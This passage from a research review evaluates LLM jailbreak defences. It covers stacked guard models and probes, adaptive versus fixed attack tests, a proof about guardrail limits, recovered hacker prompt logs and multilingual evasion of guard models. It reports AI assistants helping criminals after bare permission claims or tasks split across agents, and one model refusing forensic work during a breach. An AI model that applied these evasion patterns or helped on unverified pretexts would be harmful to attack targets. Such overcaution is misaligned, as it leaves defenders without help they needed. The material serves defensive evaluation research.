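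Choosing language models from different companies brought no clear advantage, and a filter's own accuracy did not predict how much it would add to a stack. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule list's misses by about a fifth, but the stacks of three language models already blocked every additional harmful action those rules caught. The rule list also missed 53 percent of harmful actions in a test set outside the domain it was written for. Yang's tests used fixed actions, not jailbreak prompts, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

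*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence for stacking. It compared 15 defences and their combinations, drawing on 19 jailbreak attacks. No single defence was best everywhere, but well-chosen combinations blocked many more attacks with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers. Luo and Han gave each group of attacks a fixed number of queries and chose the attacks for the defence tests by their success against models with no added defence. The results are therefore better evidence of how stacks handle attacks already in circulation than of how they handle an attacker who studies the particular stack.

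### Seven safeguards around two models

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the most direct test of whether stacked safeguards fail together. They protected Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat with seven safeguards and attacked them with 100 harmful requests. Five of the safeguards are filters:

- a likelihood filter, which looks for improbable stretches of text, much like a perplexity filter
- a token-anomaly filter, which looks for odd characters without using a language model
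- an 8-billion-parameter guard model that checks both prompts and responses
- two probes, one reading activations from an early layer of the target model and one from a middle layer

The other two change what the target model generates. A "priming" system prompt encourages refusals. An "aggregator" sends the target model several slightly garbled copies of the prompt, checks whether most of the responses refuse or comply, and returns one from the majority. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of the likelihood filter, the token-anomaly filter and the probes to block about 1 percent of ordinary instructions.

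Both attacks adapted to the safeguard they faced. One added fluent framing sentences around the request, and the other used a language model to rewrite the request. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on Vicuna over 300 attempts and the share of 100 harmless prompts that went unanswered.

| Safeguard | ASR, added framing | ASR, rewritten request | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
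| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The guard model cut the attack success rate from 74 to 3 percent against added framing. The aggregator helped a little, and the other five made no measurable difference. A developer who saw only these results would keep the guard model and drop nearly everything else.

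That advice reverses when attackers rewrite the request instead of adding framing to it. The guard model let through 19 percent of the rewritten requests, and only 22 percent succeeded with no safeguard, so it may have prevented very little. The priming prompt, which was useless against added framing, worked best against rewriting. Rewriting got past the guard model more often than added framing did, with about a thirtieth of the search effort, so a bigger search budget cannot explain its success. Alotaibi and Ahmed's explanation is that the guard model recognised the added framing as a jailbreak attempt, whereas the rewritten requests looked harmless.

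The likelihood filter's effectiveness depends just as much on the attack. The filter blocked every prompt that contained a fixed string of odd tokens, but none of the fluent prompts.

### Three measurements that researchers confuse

Two safeguards can fail together in three senses. An attacker can get the same forbidden answers past both, using a different prompt for each. Both can miss the same prompt. Or an attacker can beat the two when they run as one system. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three, and none predicts the others. The two-layer formula concerns misses on the same prompt, but a developer needs to know how often attackers beat the combined system.

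For pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model, attacks on Vicuna tended to succeed on the same requests, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.65. Much of this overlap arises because Vicuna answers some harmful requests more readily than others, whichever safeguard is present, rather than because the safeguards share blind spots. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on Vicuna with no safeguard, the two runs correlated at 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded that by more than 0.026, well within the variation between runs. Adjusting for the differences between requests lowered the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171.

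The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 on the same 800 prompts because neither blocked any of them. A researcher could mistake this for a weakness shared by two working filters. On Llama-2, a researcher could instead overestimate the middle-layer probe, which blocked 514 of 800 prompts. Nearly all of those would have failed anyway, so the probe prevented almost no harmful responses.

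All seven safeguards together had an attack success rate (ASR) of 2.3 percent against added framing on Vicuna, compared with 3 percent for the guard model alone, a difference of two attacks in 300. Without the guard model, the other six together had an ASR of 57 percent, and the best of those six alone had 65 percent. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

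Counting the requests that beat all six safeguards when each was used alone gives a predicted ASR of 47 percent, ten points too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but random variation in the attacks must account for some of it. By the two-layer formula, two runs against unguarded Vicuna that each succeed on 74 percent of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67 percent. Counting only those requests would therefore suggest a protective effect of seven points where there is no safeguard. Multiplying ASRs is even more misleading, since it would predict an ASR of 0.74⁶, or 16 percent, for six layers with no safeguards in them.

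### The cost in refused requests

The seven-safeguard stack failed to answer 83 of the 100 harmless prompts. Of those 83, 60 also went unanswered under at least one safeguard used alone, and the other 23 went unanswered only under the full stack. The stack also refused 398 of 400 prompts sampled from OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts look toxic.

These extra refusals probably come from combining the priming prompt with the aggregator. Together they give the target model garbled text and an instruction to be careful, and it refuses requests that it would have answered under either one alone. Filters that only read and block text should not have this problem, because a stack of them blocks a harmless exchange only if at least one filter would block it on its own. The 83 percent is therefore not a good estimate for an ordinary pair of input and output guardrails, although the 60 percent shows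 how quickly separate refusals add up.

The study tested one stack on two small models from 2023, using single-message requests from one benchmark. Attacks on Llama-2 succeeded too rarely for most of the comparisons to be informative. The six safeguards combined, without the guard model, had an ASR of 6.3 percent on Llama-2, compared with 5.3 percent for the best of them alone. The study shows that a safeguard's measured strength can change completely with the attack. It does not show how much a second layer adds to a current commercial system, and the separate input and output classifiers in Anthropic's 2025 tests did appear to complement each other.

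### Probes under attack

Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on Vicuna and blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts, but it blocked none of the 300 prompts with adapted framing.

The framing had lowered the probe's scores so much that even the highest-scoring attack prompt, at −10.5, was well below the blocking threshold of −5.2. The AUROC was correct for the prompts used to calculate it, but it does not measure how well the probe detects prompts that an attacker selects because they score low.

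The early-layer probe was weak from the start. It separated two collections of harmless prompts (AUROC 0.87) better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones (0.64), which suggests it had mostly learned to recognise topic or style. Thresholds also did not carry over between collections: the middle-layer probe, set to block about 1 percent of ordinary instructions, blocked 26 percent of the benchmark's harmless prompts.

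These were simple linear probes trained for one experiment. The combination of probe and classifier in Constitutional Classifiers++ held up much better against human testers, so the result does not show that probes are weak in general.

### Why fixed test sets overstate robustness

A fixed test set contains prompts written in advance, often to beat an older system. The guardrail's developers may have trained it on the same prompts or similar ones. An adaptive attacker targets the guardrail being tested and keeps changing the prompt until it gets through.

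The two tests also calculate different things. For each request r, let a(x) be 1 if the guardrail allows prompt x, and h(x) be 1 if the response is harmful. A fixed test uses one prompt x_r per request, while an adaptive attacker can choose from a set of prompts X_r:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{fixed}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r}a(x_r)\,h(x_r)\qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{adaptive}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r}\max_{x\in X_r}a(x)\,h(x)$$

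The adaptive rate is at least as high as the fixed one if the attacker's options include the fixed prompt. The gap depends on how many prompts the attacker can try and what the system reveals after each one. If a guardrail returns its score, the attacker can see whether a change helped even when the guardrail blocks the prompt.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. Most of the defences had reported ASRs near zero, but under adaptive attacks most had ASRs above 90 percent. Four of the 12 were stand-alone filters. Prompt Guard, Google's Model Armor and a detector from Protect AI each let through more than 90 percent of attacks, and PIGuard let through 71 percent. The attacks on these four were prompt injections, so the figures are not jailbreak rates. The automated attacker also received the filter's score,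 which a commercial service would usually hide.

People were better attackers than the automated search. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people beat every defence in the scenarios tested. On the subset used to compare the two, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Stacked guardrails can still fail against attackers who adapt to them. McKenzie and colleagues built a pipeline of input and output filters that held the ASR on a set of dangerous requests at zero against attacks not designed for it, but an attack tailored to each part of the pipeline raised the ASR to 71 percent. Nasr and colleagues also found that their attacks still worked against several filters combined. They still consider filters worth having because these are easy to deploy and stop unsophisticated attackers.

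Adaptive tests also have a weakness, because their results depend on the attacker's skill and budget. If an attack fails, a better one might have worked. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed ample computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break, so a defence broken in minutes could get the same score as one that took days to break.

Fixed tests remain useful for known attacks because old attacks stay in use. The security company Bitsight found jailbreak prompts from 2023 still circulating. A guardrail that fails on those prompts will fail against people who just copy and paste them.

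### Vassilev's proof

Vassilev (2025), a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tries to prove that no defence can hold against a determined attacker. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. NIST publicised the proof in June 2026 as showing that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt.

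The proof represents the guardrails as a checker, a program C(T, p) that returns 1 exactly when p is a valid proof of the statement T. The proof assumes that the AI system makes every decision by computation, that prompts can be any length and that computing power is unlimited. It also requires the policy to forbid infinitely many prompts. Vassilev argues that the policy does, because adding harmless text to the longest forbidden prompt would produce a longer one that is also forbidden.

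For a forbidden prompt x and a number n, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". The argument then runs as follows:

1. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, T is true for infinitely many of them.
2. Suppose that the checker could verify T for one of these prompts. Then a search program could go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first, until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt.
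3. The search program consists of some fixed code and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. When n is large, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
4. A program shorter than n bits would then output x, although T says that no such program exists. So the checker can never verify T for any forbidden prompt, even where T is true.

The theorem does not establish Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy. The statement that the checker cannot prove is about the length of computer programs, not whether x is harmful, and a guardrail can block x without knowing the shortest program that outputs it. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt is finite and the theorem applies to it, but no jailbreak gets past it.

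Such a filter would be useless, so the more important claim is that every *useful* guardrail can be beaten. Vassilev also gives informal reasons to believe this. Language is ambiguous, the same sentence can be a historical question or a request for attack instructions, and there are endless ways to hide an intention. Together with results like those of Nasr and colleagues, these reasons make the claim plausible but don't prove it.

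Real models accept prompts only up to a maximum length, so Vassilev repeats the argument for a finite set of prompts. A table could in principle list the correct verdict for each one, but nobody could build it because there are far too many prompts to examine. The obstacle for real systems is therefore the amount of work required, which the proof doesn't measure. It gives no method for finding a prompt that defeats a guardrail and no estimate of how rare such prompts are. Nor does it distinguish a guardrail that fails on the tenth attempt from one that fails on the ten-millionth, though that difference would matter to developers.

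In NIST's announcement, Vassilev recommends that developers use red teams to search constantly for new attacks, update the guardrails with what they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford. Updating helps because a prompt that beat the old guardrails may fail against the new ones. Piet and colleagues, for example, found that weekly retraining kept a detector effective against reused templates.

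### What recovered prompt logs show

Criminals do not yet seem to need much effort to get past guardrails. In August 2026, the security research group Cisco Talos published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of prompt logs and other files left behind by people using AI for hacking, fraud and vulnerability research. The files came from computers running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had exposed the files by accident and had mostly used closed models.

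Talos found that users mostly just claimed to have permission or to own the equipment, or described the work as a security competition or bug bounty. It found no elaborate encoding. Some users saved the claim of permission in the assistant's long-term memory, so that it applied to every later session. Others divided a project across sessions and files. The operators of one hacking framework, Hephaestus, split each operation among more than a dozen agents with narrow tasks and neutral wording. Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted, and the operators broke into several systems, mainly in Southeast Asia.

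Better recognition of jailbreak wording would not have stopped most of this. A penetration tester and a criminal may ask for the same network scan, and neither the prompt nor the response shows who owns the network. One model objected to a bulk-email scheme because the recipients had never signed up, but dropped the objection when the operator claimed they were former users. A guardrail cannot check such a claim from the text alone, although it could require proof of permission, as some models in the logs did.

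Refusals sometimes came too late. One user building a tool to flood websites with traffic first described it as a test of a home network, and the model began to refuse only after it had supplied the basic software. The user already seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. An output guardrail that judged each response separately could also have let the software through, because the user's purpose became clear only later in the conversation.

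Several users wrote in languages other than English, including Turkish and Brazilian Portuguese, apparently because they worked in those languages. Talos does not list changing language among the methods of evasion. This resembles the scenario that Deng and colleagues call unintentional, at least in the choice of language.

The logs are not enough to calculate an attack success rate. They cover only people careless enough to leave files exposed, and Talos gives no count of failed attempts. It is also usually unclear from a log whether a refusal came from a separate guardrail or from the model's safety training. The logs concern cybersecurity, where harmless and harmful requests overlap far more than they do for chemical weapons.

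Stricter filters would also block some people defending against these attacks. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* reports that during a July 2026 breach at the AI company Hugging Face, the company's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the response.

One operator in the logs, who was targeting an app inside Telegram, argued at length with a model that refused to help, then switched to an uncensored model that did the work. Such models limit Vassilev's strategy, because no guardrail can make an attack harder than it would be with an unguarded model capable of the job.

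## How guard models score translated and mixed-language prompts

A guard model should give a request the same verdict in Bengali as in English, but few researchers have checked. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 papers on multilingual safety. Researchers classified only responses in 33 of them and only prompts in three. A fair test also needs harmless prompts in each language.

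### Why a filter might fail in another language

A guard model learns languages from web text, but it learns what to block from a much smaller set of labelled examples, most of them in English. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces a multilingual guard model, argues that a guard can understand a language and still misjudge harm in it, because its training did not teach it to separate safe from unsafe text in that language. Guard models tend to score worse in languages with less web text, but those languages also tend to have worse machine translation and to split into more tokens, so the lower scores alone do not show that a lack of safety data is the cause.

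A comparison of two related models comes closer to testing it. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) machine-translated 600 prompts from English safety tests into seven Southeast Asian languages and had fluent speakers correct the translations. They scored filters by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds and is 100 for a perfect filter. Llama Guard 3, which Meta made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on safety examples, outscored the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with instructions to act as a filter by 4.1 points in English, 8.4 in Tamil and 10.0 in Burmese. Safety training helped most in the languages where the ordinary model was weakest. Either it carries over between languages or Meta's training data included some Tamil and Burmese.

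Another possible cause is the way models split words. The programs that cut text into tokens keep many English words whole but break words in less common languages into fragments. Researchers call the average number of tokens per word "fertility". High fertility makes models worse at ordinary language tasks, but its effect on safety behaviour has not been mapped, according to *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026). A classifier that takes in 512 tokens at a time, such as Prompt Guard 2, covers less of a prompt in a high-fertility language, so a harmful request is more likely to be split across two segments.

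The third explanation is that a guard model can apply what it learned from English to a Swahili request only if it represents the request's meaning much as it would in English. The codebook filter's results fit this explanation, since it scored Arabic translations of both harmful and harmless prompts lower than the English originals. But that filter compares prompts with known English attacks, so it probably depends more on matching representations than a guard model does.

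Mistranslation can make a filter look worse than it is, since a mistranslated prompt may be harmless. Krasnodębska and colleagues warn that automatic translation often changes the meaning of test prompts in low-resource languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested this with 1.9 million responses to MultiJail prompts. Overall, translation quality was only weakly related to failures, although severe mistranslations accounted for some extreme cases. The "guardrails" in that title are the models' own refusals, so the finding may not apply to separate filters. The best evidence on filters comes from Tasawong and colleagues, who still found an average gap of 5.7 AUPRC points between English and the other languages after people corrected the translations.

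Removing poor translations from a guard model's training data may not help. Kumar, Jain and colleagues found in *PolyGuard* (2025) that doing so did not reliably improve either of two guard models.

### The 2024 benchmark

*Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (Yang, Roth and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic comparison of guard models across languages. The researchers tested four openly available guards on seven collections of prompts. Three existed only in English, so the researchers translated them with Google Translate into Chinese, German, Russian, Arabic, Korean, Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili.

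They also used MultiJail, whose prompts are all harmful, and CSRT, whose prompts mix languages. CSRT's developers used GPT-4 to combine versions of a MultiJail prompt in different languages into one message. The table gives F1, with approximate recall in brackets. The recall figures for "other languages" are rough because they come from combined scores.

| Guard model | English | Other languages | Mixed |
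|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Defensive | 94.5 (90%) | 83.8 (72%) | 86.3 (76%) |
| MD-Judge | 92.3 (86%) | 37.1 (23%) | 49.6 (33%) |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75.3 (60%) | 62.7 (46%) | 62.8 (46%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.2 (67%) | 76.7 (62%) | 75.3 (60%) |

A developer who compared only the English scores would choose MD-Judge over Llama Guard 3, but MD-Judge missed more than three-quarters of the translated attacks. Llama Guard 3 performed almost as well on the translated attacks as on the English ones, but it missed about a third of the attacks in English.

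Kumar and colleagues ran the same four guards on MultiJail again, with labels from automatic classifiers, and every F1 score for English and for the other languages was within five points of the scores above. The contrast between MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3 therefore appeared in both experiments.

Yang and colleagues also grouped the languages by resource tier for one guard, Aegis-Defensive. On translated versions of ToxicChat, its F1 was 63.8 in English, 53.7 in high-resource languages, 45.0 in medium-resource languages and 23.1 in the low-resource languages, Bengali and Swahili. On the Aegis test set, which comes from the same project as the guard, F1 fell less, from 85.0 in English to 66.7 in the low-resource languages.

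### Harmless prompts that filters block

Yang and colleagues found that Aegis-Defensive blocked a large share of harmless prompts in low-resource languages. False alarms lower F1 too, so the model's falling F1 does not necessarily mean that it missed more attacks. False alarms matter especially in real chatbot traffic like ToxicChat's, where most messages are harmless.

Over-flagging can raise a guard's score on a test set with no harmless prompts. XSafety contains only unsafe prompts, and Aegis-Defensive's F1 there was 67.6 in English and 73.1 in other languages. Yang and colleagues suggest that over-flagging explains the higher score. Over-flagging could also have raised the guard's scores on MultiJail, so its recall of 72 percent on translated attacks is hard to interpret.

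Tasawong and colleagues included harmless prompts in every language, so missed attacks can be distinguished from false alarms. Each cell in the table gives recall, calculated from the published F1 and false positive rate (FPR), followed by the FPR.

| Filter | English | Tamil | Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 79% / 12% | 69% / 11% | 57% / 11% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 70% / 9% | 76% / 45% | 65% / 36% |
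| PolyGuard-Qwen (8B) | 93% / 34% | 70% / 32% | 77% / 51% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 54% / 5% | 12% / 1% | 0% / 0% |

Llama Guard 3 provides the clearest evidence of a language gap. It caught 79 percent of harmful prompts in English but 57 percent in Burmese, while its false positive rate (FPR) hardly changed. Llama Guard 4 caught slightly more harmful prompts in Tamil than in English, but only by blocking almost half of the harmless ones, so recall alone would have made it look better in Tamil.

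OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of the Burmese prompts. A lower threshold would not have fixed this, because the service ranked the prompts only about as well as chance. Its AUPRC was 58.3, and random ranking would score about 58 because about 58 percent of the prompts are harmful.

The harmless prompts came from safety benchmarks, and some resemble attacks, so the false positive rates would probably be lower in ordinary conversation. Still, Llama Guard 4 scored the same harmless prompts in English and Tamil, so their difficulty does not explain why its false positive rate was five times as high in Tamil.

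In the 2024 benchmark, MD-Judge instead missed attacks that it would have caught in English. Too little safety data in a language may make a guard unreliable without determining whether it misses attacks or flags harmless prompts.

A filter's scores can shift between languages, which can change the kind of mistake it makes. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested filters on implicit hate, which avoids openly abusive words. One trained classifier typically gave harmless text a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a single threshold of 0.5, it would tend to let text through in French and block it in Portuguese, whether or not the text was hateful. Separate thresholds would make blocking rates more even across languages, but this classifier could hardly tell hateful from harmless text in any language.

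The same study tested two sizes of Qwen3Guard and one version of PolyGuard. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless text that the guard passes, so guessing would score 0.5. Depending on the language, the larger Qwen3Guard scored between 0.54 and 0.84 and PolyGuard between 0.54 and 0.87, while individual native speakers scored between 0.70 and 0.99. The developers built these guards to judge requests to a language model under a broad safety policy, so a test on hate speech may understate how well they do that.

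*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) kept the material that guards had to judge the same and changed only the language of the user's request to an AI agent. The change affected the guards' verdicts in a way that rewording the request in English did not explain.

### Mixed-language prompts

Mixing languages hides some of the words a filter could recognise. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a survey of language models that handle mixed-language text, calls this lexical dilution. The survey predicts that filters will do worse on mixed prompts than on English ones, and Yang and colleagues found this for all four guards.

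Mixed-language prompts were generally no harder to detect than fully translated ones. Aegis-Defensive and MD-Judge scored higher on mixed prompts, Llama Guard 2 scored the same, and Llama Guard 3 scored 1.4 points lower. Kumar and colleagues found a similar order on the Aegis test set, where MD-Judge had an F1 of 83.0 in English, 74.1 on mixed prompts and 42.5 on translated prompts. Of the eight existing filters they tested on all three versions, seven did better on mixed prompts than on translated ones, and Google's moderation service scored almost the same on both.

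The likely reason is that a mixed prompt still contains words in languages the filter handles well. If the harmful subject is still named in English, that word alone may be enough for the filter to flag the prompt. This would help MD-Judge most, because its performance differs most between English and other languages.

Those remaining words help a guard less if it already handles each language well separately, and the mixing itself may make it less accurate. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven existing guards on MultiJail and CSRT. The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for six of them.

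| Guard model | MultiJail | Mixed (CSRT) |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 (8B) | 85 | 79 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 80 | 63 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 78 | 81 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 77 | 56 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 63 | 61 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 57 | 63 |

If every prompt is counted as harmful, Qwen3Guard caught roughly 63 percent of the MultiJail prompts but only 39 percent of the mixed ones. The model covers 119 languages and dialects, so support for many languages does not guarantee that a guard can handle several of them in one sentence. Nine of the eleven guards scored lower on the mixed prompts, the opposite of the pattern in the earlier tests.

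Newer guards do not fully explain the reversal. Zhao and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 an F1 of 63 on MultiJail, whereas Yang and colleagues reported 80 in English and 77 in other languages. The two teams must have run or scored the test differently, so it is safer to compare results within each study than across the two. In Zhao and colleagues' study, Qwen3Guard lost 21 points, which is far too much to dismiss as noise.

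CSRT's mixing is also artificial. It combines several languages in one machine-written message, whereas bilingual people usually combine two, in ways that other speakers of both would recognise. *Going PLACES* (2026) used mixed prompts that people in the Global South wrote to test image generators. The researchers translated the non-English parts into English and compared the verdicts of ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, on both versions. ShieldGemma flagged 2.13 percent of the prompts in English but passed them in their mixed form. Because it classified more than 90 percent of the prompts as safe in either form, that 2.13 percent is at least a fifth of the prompts it flagged in English.

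### Foreign-language requests under a jailbreak instruction

An attacker can also put a foreign-language request under an English jailbreak instruction. Yang and colleagues tested this with the MultiJail prompts. They then replaced the English instruction with foreign-language ones generated with AutoDAN, a method that automatically writes fluent attack text. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Guard model | English instruction, English request | English instruction, foreign request | Foreign instruction, foreign request |
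|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Defensive | 99.2 | 100.0 | 72.7 |
| MD-Judge | 100.0 | 99.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 64.2 | 51.1 | 40.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.9 | 71.4 | 68.0 |

MD-Judge caught about 23 percent of the foreign-language requests on their own, but 99 percent when they came with the English instruction. That instruction tells a model to ignore its ethical limits, which a filter can recognise as a warning sign without understanding the request itself. The higher rate therefore does not mean that MD-Judge became better at reading Swahili.

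The English instruction that helps MD-Judge here could also make it block harmless prompts. Yang and colleagues did not report testing the instruction above harmless foreign-language requests. If MD-Judge blocked those too, its near-perfect score would reflect only the instruction.

Adding the English instruction made both Llama Guards catch fewer of the foreign-language requests. Llama Guard 3 caught about 62 percent of the requests alone and 56 percent with the instruction, while Llama Guard 2 fell from 46 to 34 percent. The instruction seems to have drawn these guards' attention away from the request, as framing text usually does.

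Foreign-language instructions lowered detection for all four guards, and MD-Judge caught only about 7 percent of those prompts. But the instructions differed in more than language, because the English one was a single known text and AutoDAN generated new ones in the other languages. English AutoDAN prompts already got past the original Llama Guard about half the time in Wang and colleagues' tests. Yang and colleagues had no English AutoDAN prompts for comparison, so their results cannot show how much of the drop came from the language.

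### The language of the policy

Many guard models judge text against a written policy, which developers usually write in English. That could put other languages at a disadvantage, because the guard has to apply English rules to Swahili text, for example. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tested this with conversations in African languages. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 50.2 when both the policy and the conversation were in English, 44.5 when only the conversation was in an African language, and 37.6 when the policy was translated too.

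Llama Guard 3 therefore worked better with an English policy, perhaps because it follows instructions best in English. Errors in the translated policies could also have contributed, although the researchers kept only translations that scored above 70 percent for quality.

The content of a guard's policy can matter more than the language it is written in. Yang and colleagues replaced each guard's standard policy with one written for the test set. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts, this raised Llama Guard 2's F1 from 40.3 to 53.3 in English and from 35.8 to 51.8 in other languages. But on another test set, the same change lowered MD-Judge's F1 in other languages from 67.0 to 63.6.

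Mozilla.ai, which develops open-source AI tools, ran a small test described in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*. It used 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask, each in English and Farsi. Three language models answered the questions, and three guardrails assessed the answers against the same policy, once in English and once in Farsi. FlowJudge and Glider scored the answers on a five-point scale, while the third guardrail, built on GPT-5-nano, only labelled each answer as following the policy or not.

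The table shows how many of the 60 answers from each model got a different result when the policy's language changed. For FlowJudge and Glider, only a difference of two points or more counts. The GPT-5-nano figures are averages over three runs.

| Guardrail | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Glider | 22 | 24 | 32 |
| GPT-5-nano | 6 | 8 | 13 |

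Glider's scores for 43 percent of the answers differed by at least two points between the two policies, although the policies had the same meaning. In five of six comparisons, its average scores were closer to a Farsi-speaking human annotator's when it used the English policy, which agrees with the African-language result.

FlowJudge appears far more consistent, partly because it gave nearly everything a high score. The annotator rated Mistral Small's Farsi answers about half a point lower than its English ones, while FlowJudge, using the English policy, rated the Farsi answers almost half a point higher. A guardrail's scores can therefore stay stable when the policy changes language, even if the guardrail fails to detect that the answers are worse in one language.

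The guardrails' explanations were unreliable too. Glider's output included criticism of an answer for misusing terms that did not appear in it and, in another case, an unsupported assumption that the user was Syrian. Fabrications like these were more common when the policy or the conversation was in Farsi.

Mozilla.ai's test used one annotator and ran Glider and FlowJudge only once, so some of Glider's changes may be random. It also measured the quality and safety of advice, not the detection of jailbreak prompts. Its results matter most to developers who write their own policies, since they cannot assume a translated policy will produce the same decisions.

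### How far the gap has closed

Tasawong and colleagues' benchmark allows the fairest comparison of recent guards because it has corrected translations, harmless prompts and a score that does not depend on one threshold. The table gives each guard's AUPRC for the 600 prompts in English and its average AUPRC across the seven Southeast Asian languages.

| Filter | English | Southeast Asian languages | Gap |
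|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with instructions to act as a filter | 94.9 | 92.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 94.1 | 90.6 | 3.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 93.9 | 90.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 92.6 | 84.6 | 8.0 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen (8B) | 92.2 | 85.2 | 7.0 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 88.0 | 78.3 | 9.7 |
| Google Model Armor | 79.1 | 72.5 | 6.6 |

Newer guards do not always have a smaller gap. Qwen3Guard, from 2025, had the same gap as Llama Guard 3, from 2024, and Llama Guard 4's gap was more than twice its predecessor's. The best filters lost only a few points on average, far less than MD-Judge lost in 2024. Because MD-Judge was already an outlier then, comparing them with it exaggerates how much guards have improved since.

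A small average gap in AUPRC can also accompany a large gap in recall. Llama Guard 3's average AUPRC gap is 3.5 points, but its recall was 22 points lower in Burmese than in English. It also blocked about 12 percent of harmless English prompts in this test. Developers who need a much lower false positive rate (FPR) would have to raise the threshold, which would reduce recall in every language, possibly by different amounts.

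The choice of threshold explains some of the poor scores, but not all. Tasawong and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma reached their best F1 at a threshold of about 0.1, not the usual 0.5. Lowering the threshold would help a filter that ranks prompts well but scores them too low. It would not help much with Llama Guard 4 in Tamil, where AUPRC fell from 92.6 to 76.2, because the filter is worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones in that language.

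Another part of the gap concerns local knowledge. Tasawong and colleagues wrote prompts asking for content that encourages people to break local norms or taboos in Southeast Asia. Llama Guard 3 scored 56.7 on these prompts in English and 47.4 in the local languages, so most of the difficulty was already present in English. An instruction to consider local norms lowered GPT-4o's score in the local languages by 1.5 points but raised the score of SEA-LION, a model trained on much more Southeast Asian text, by 7.3 points.

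Zhao and colleagues found still larger failures on prompts generated directly in each language from regional laws and guidelines. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version caught 44 percent of the simple harmful prompts and 4 percent of those disguised as professional or official enquiries. But the 13 language settings included English, and the rules covered content that ordinary guards were not trained to block. gpt-oss-safeguard, which received the relevant rule with each prompt, caught 94 percent of the simple prompts and 72 percent of the disguised ones. The difference suggests that missing rules, as well as unfamiliar languages, caused many of the failures. The labels are also uncertain, since human annotators agreed with them only 81.6 percent of the time.

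Translating a prompt into a widely used language therefore now weakens the best recent guards only modestly, at least when the prompt's harm is obvious in any country. Burmese and Tamil remain much harder for several of them, and some handle mixed-language prompts worse than translated ones. A developer choosing a guard for a particular language would need its recall and false positive rate in that language, since they would learn little from its age, its English score or its average over many languages.

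## Whether another language raises attack success for the whole system

A guard model that misses more prompts in Burmese than in English makes a system less safe only if the target model then answers those prompts harmfully. Most research on jailbreaks across languages has examined that second step alone. Six studies tested only the target model's trained refusals, with no external filter:

- Yong and colleagues and Deng and colleagues, who translated harmful requests for GPT-4 in 2023
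- Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, who mixed up to ten languages in one prompt
- *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, which compared 61 model configurations in ten languages
- Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, who prepared prompts in seven African languages
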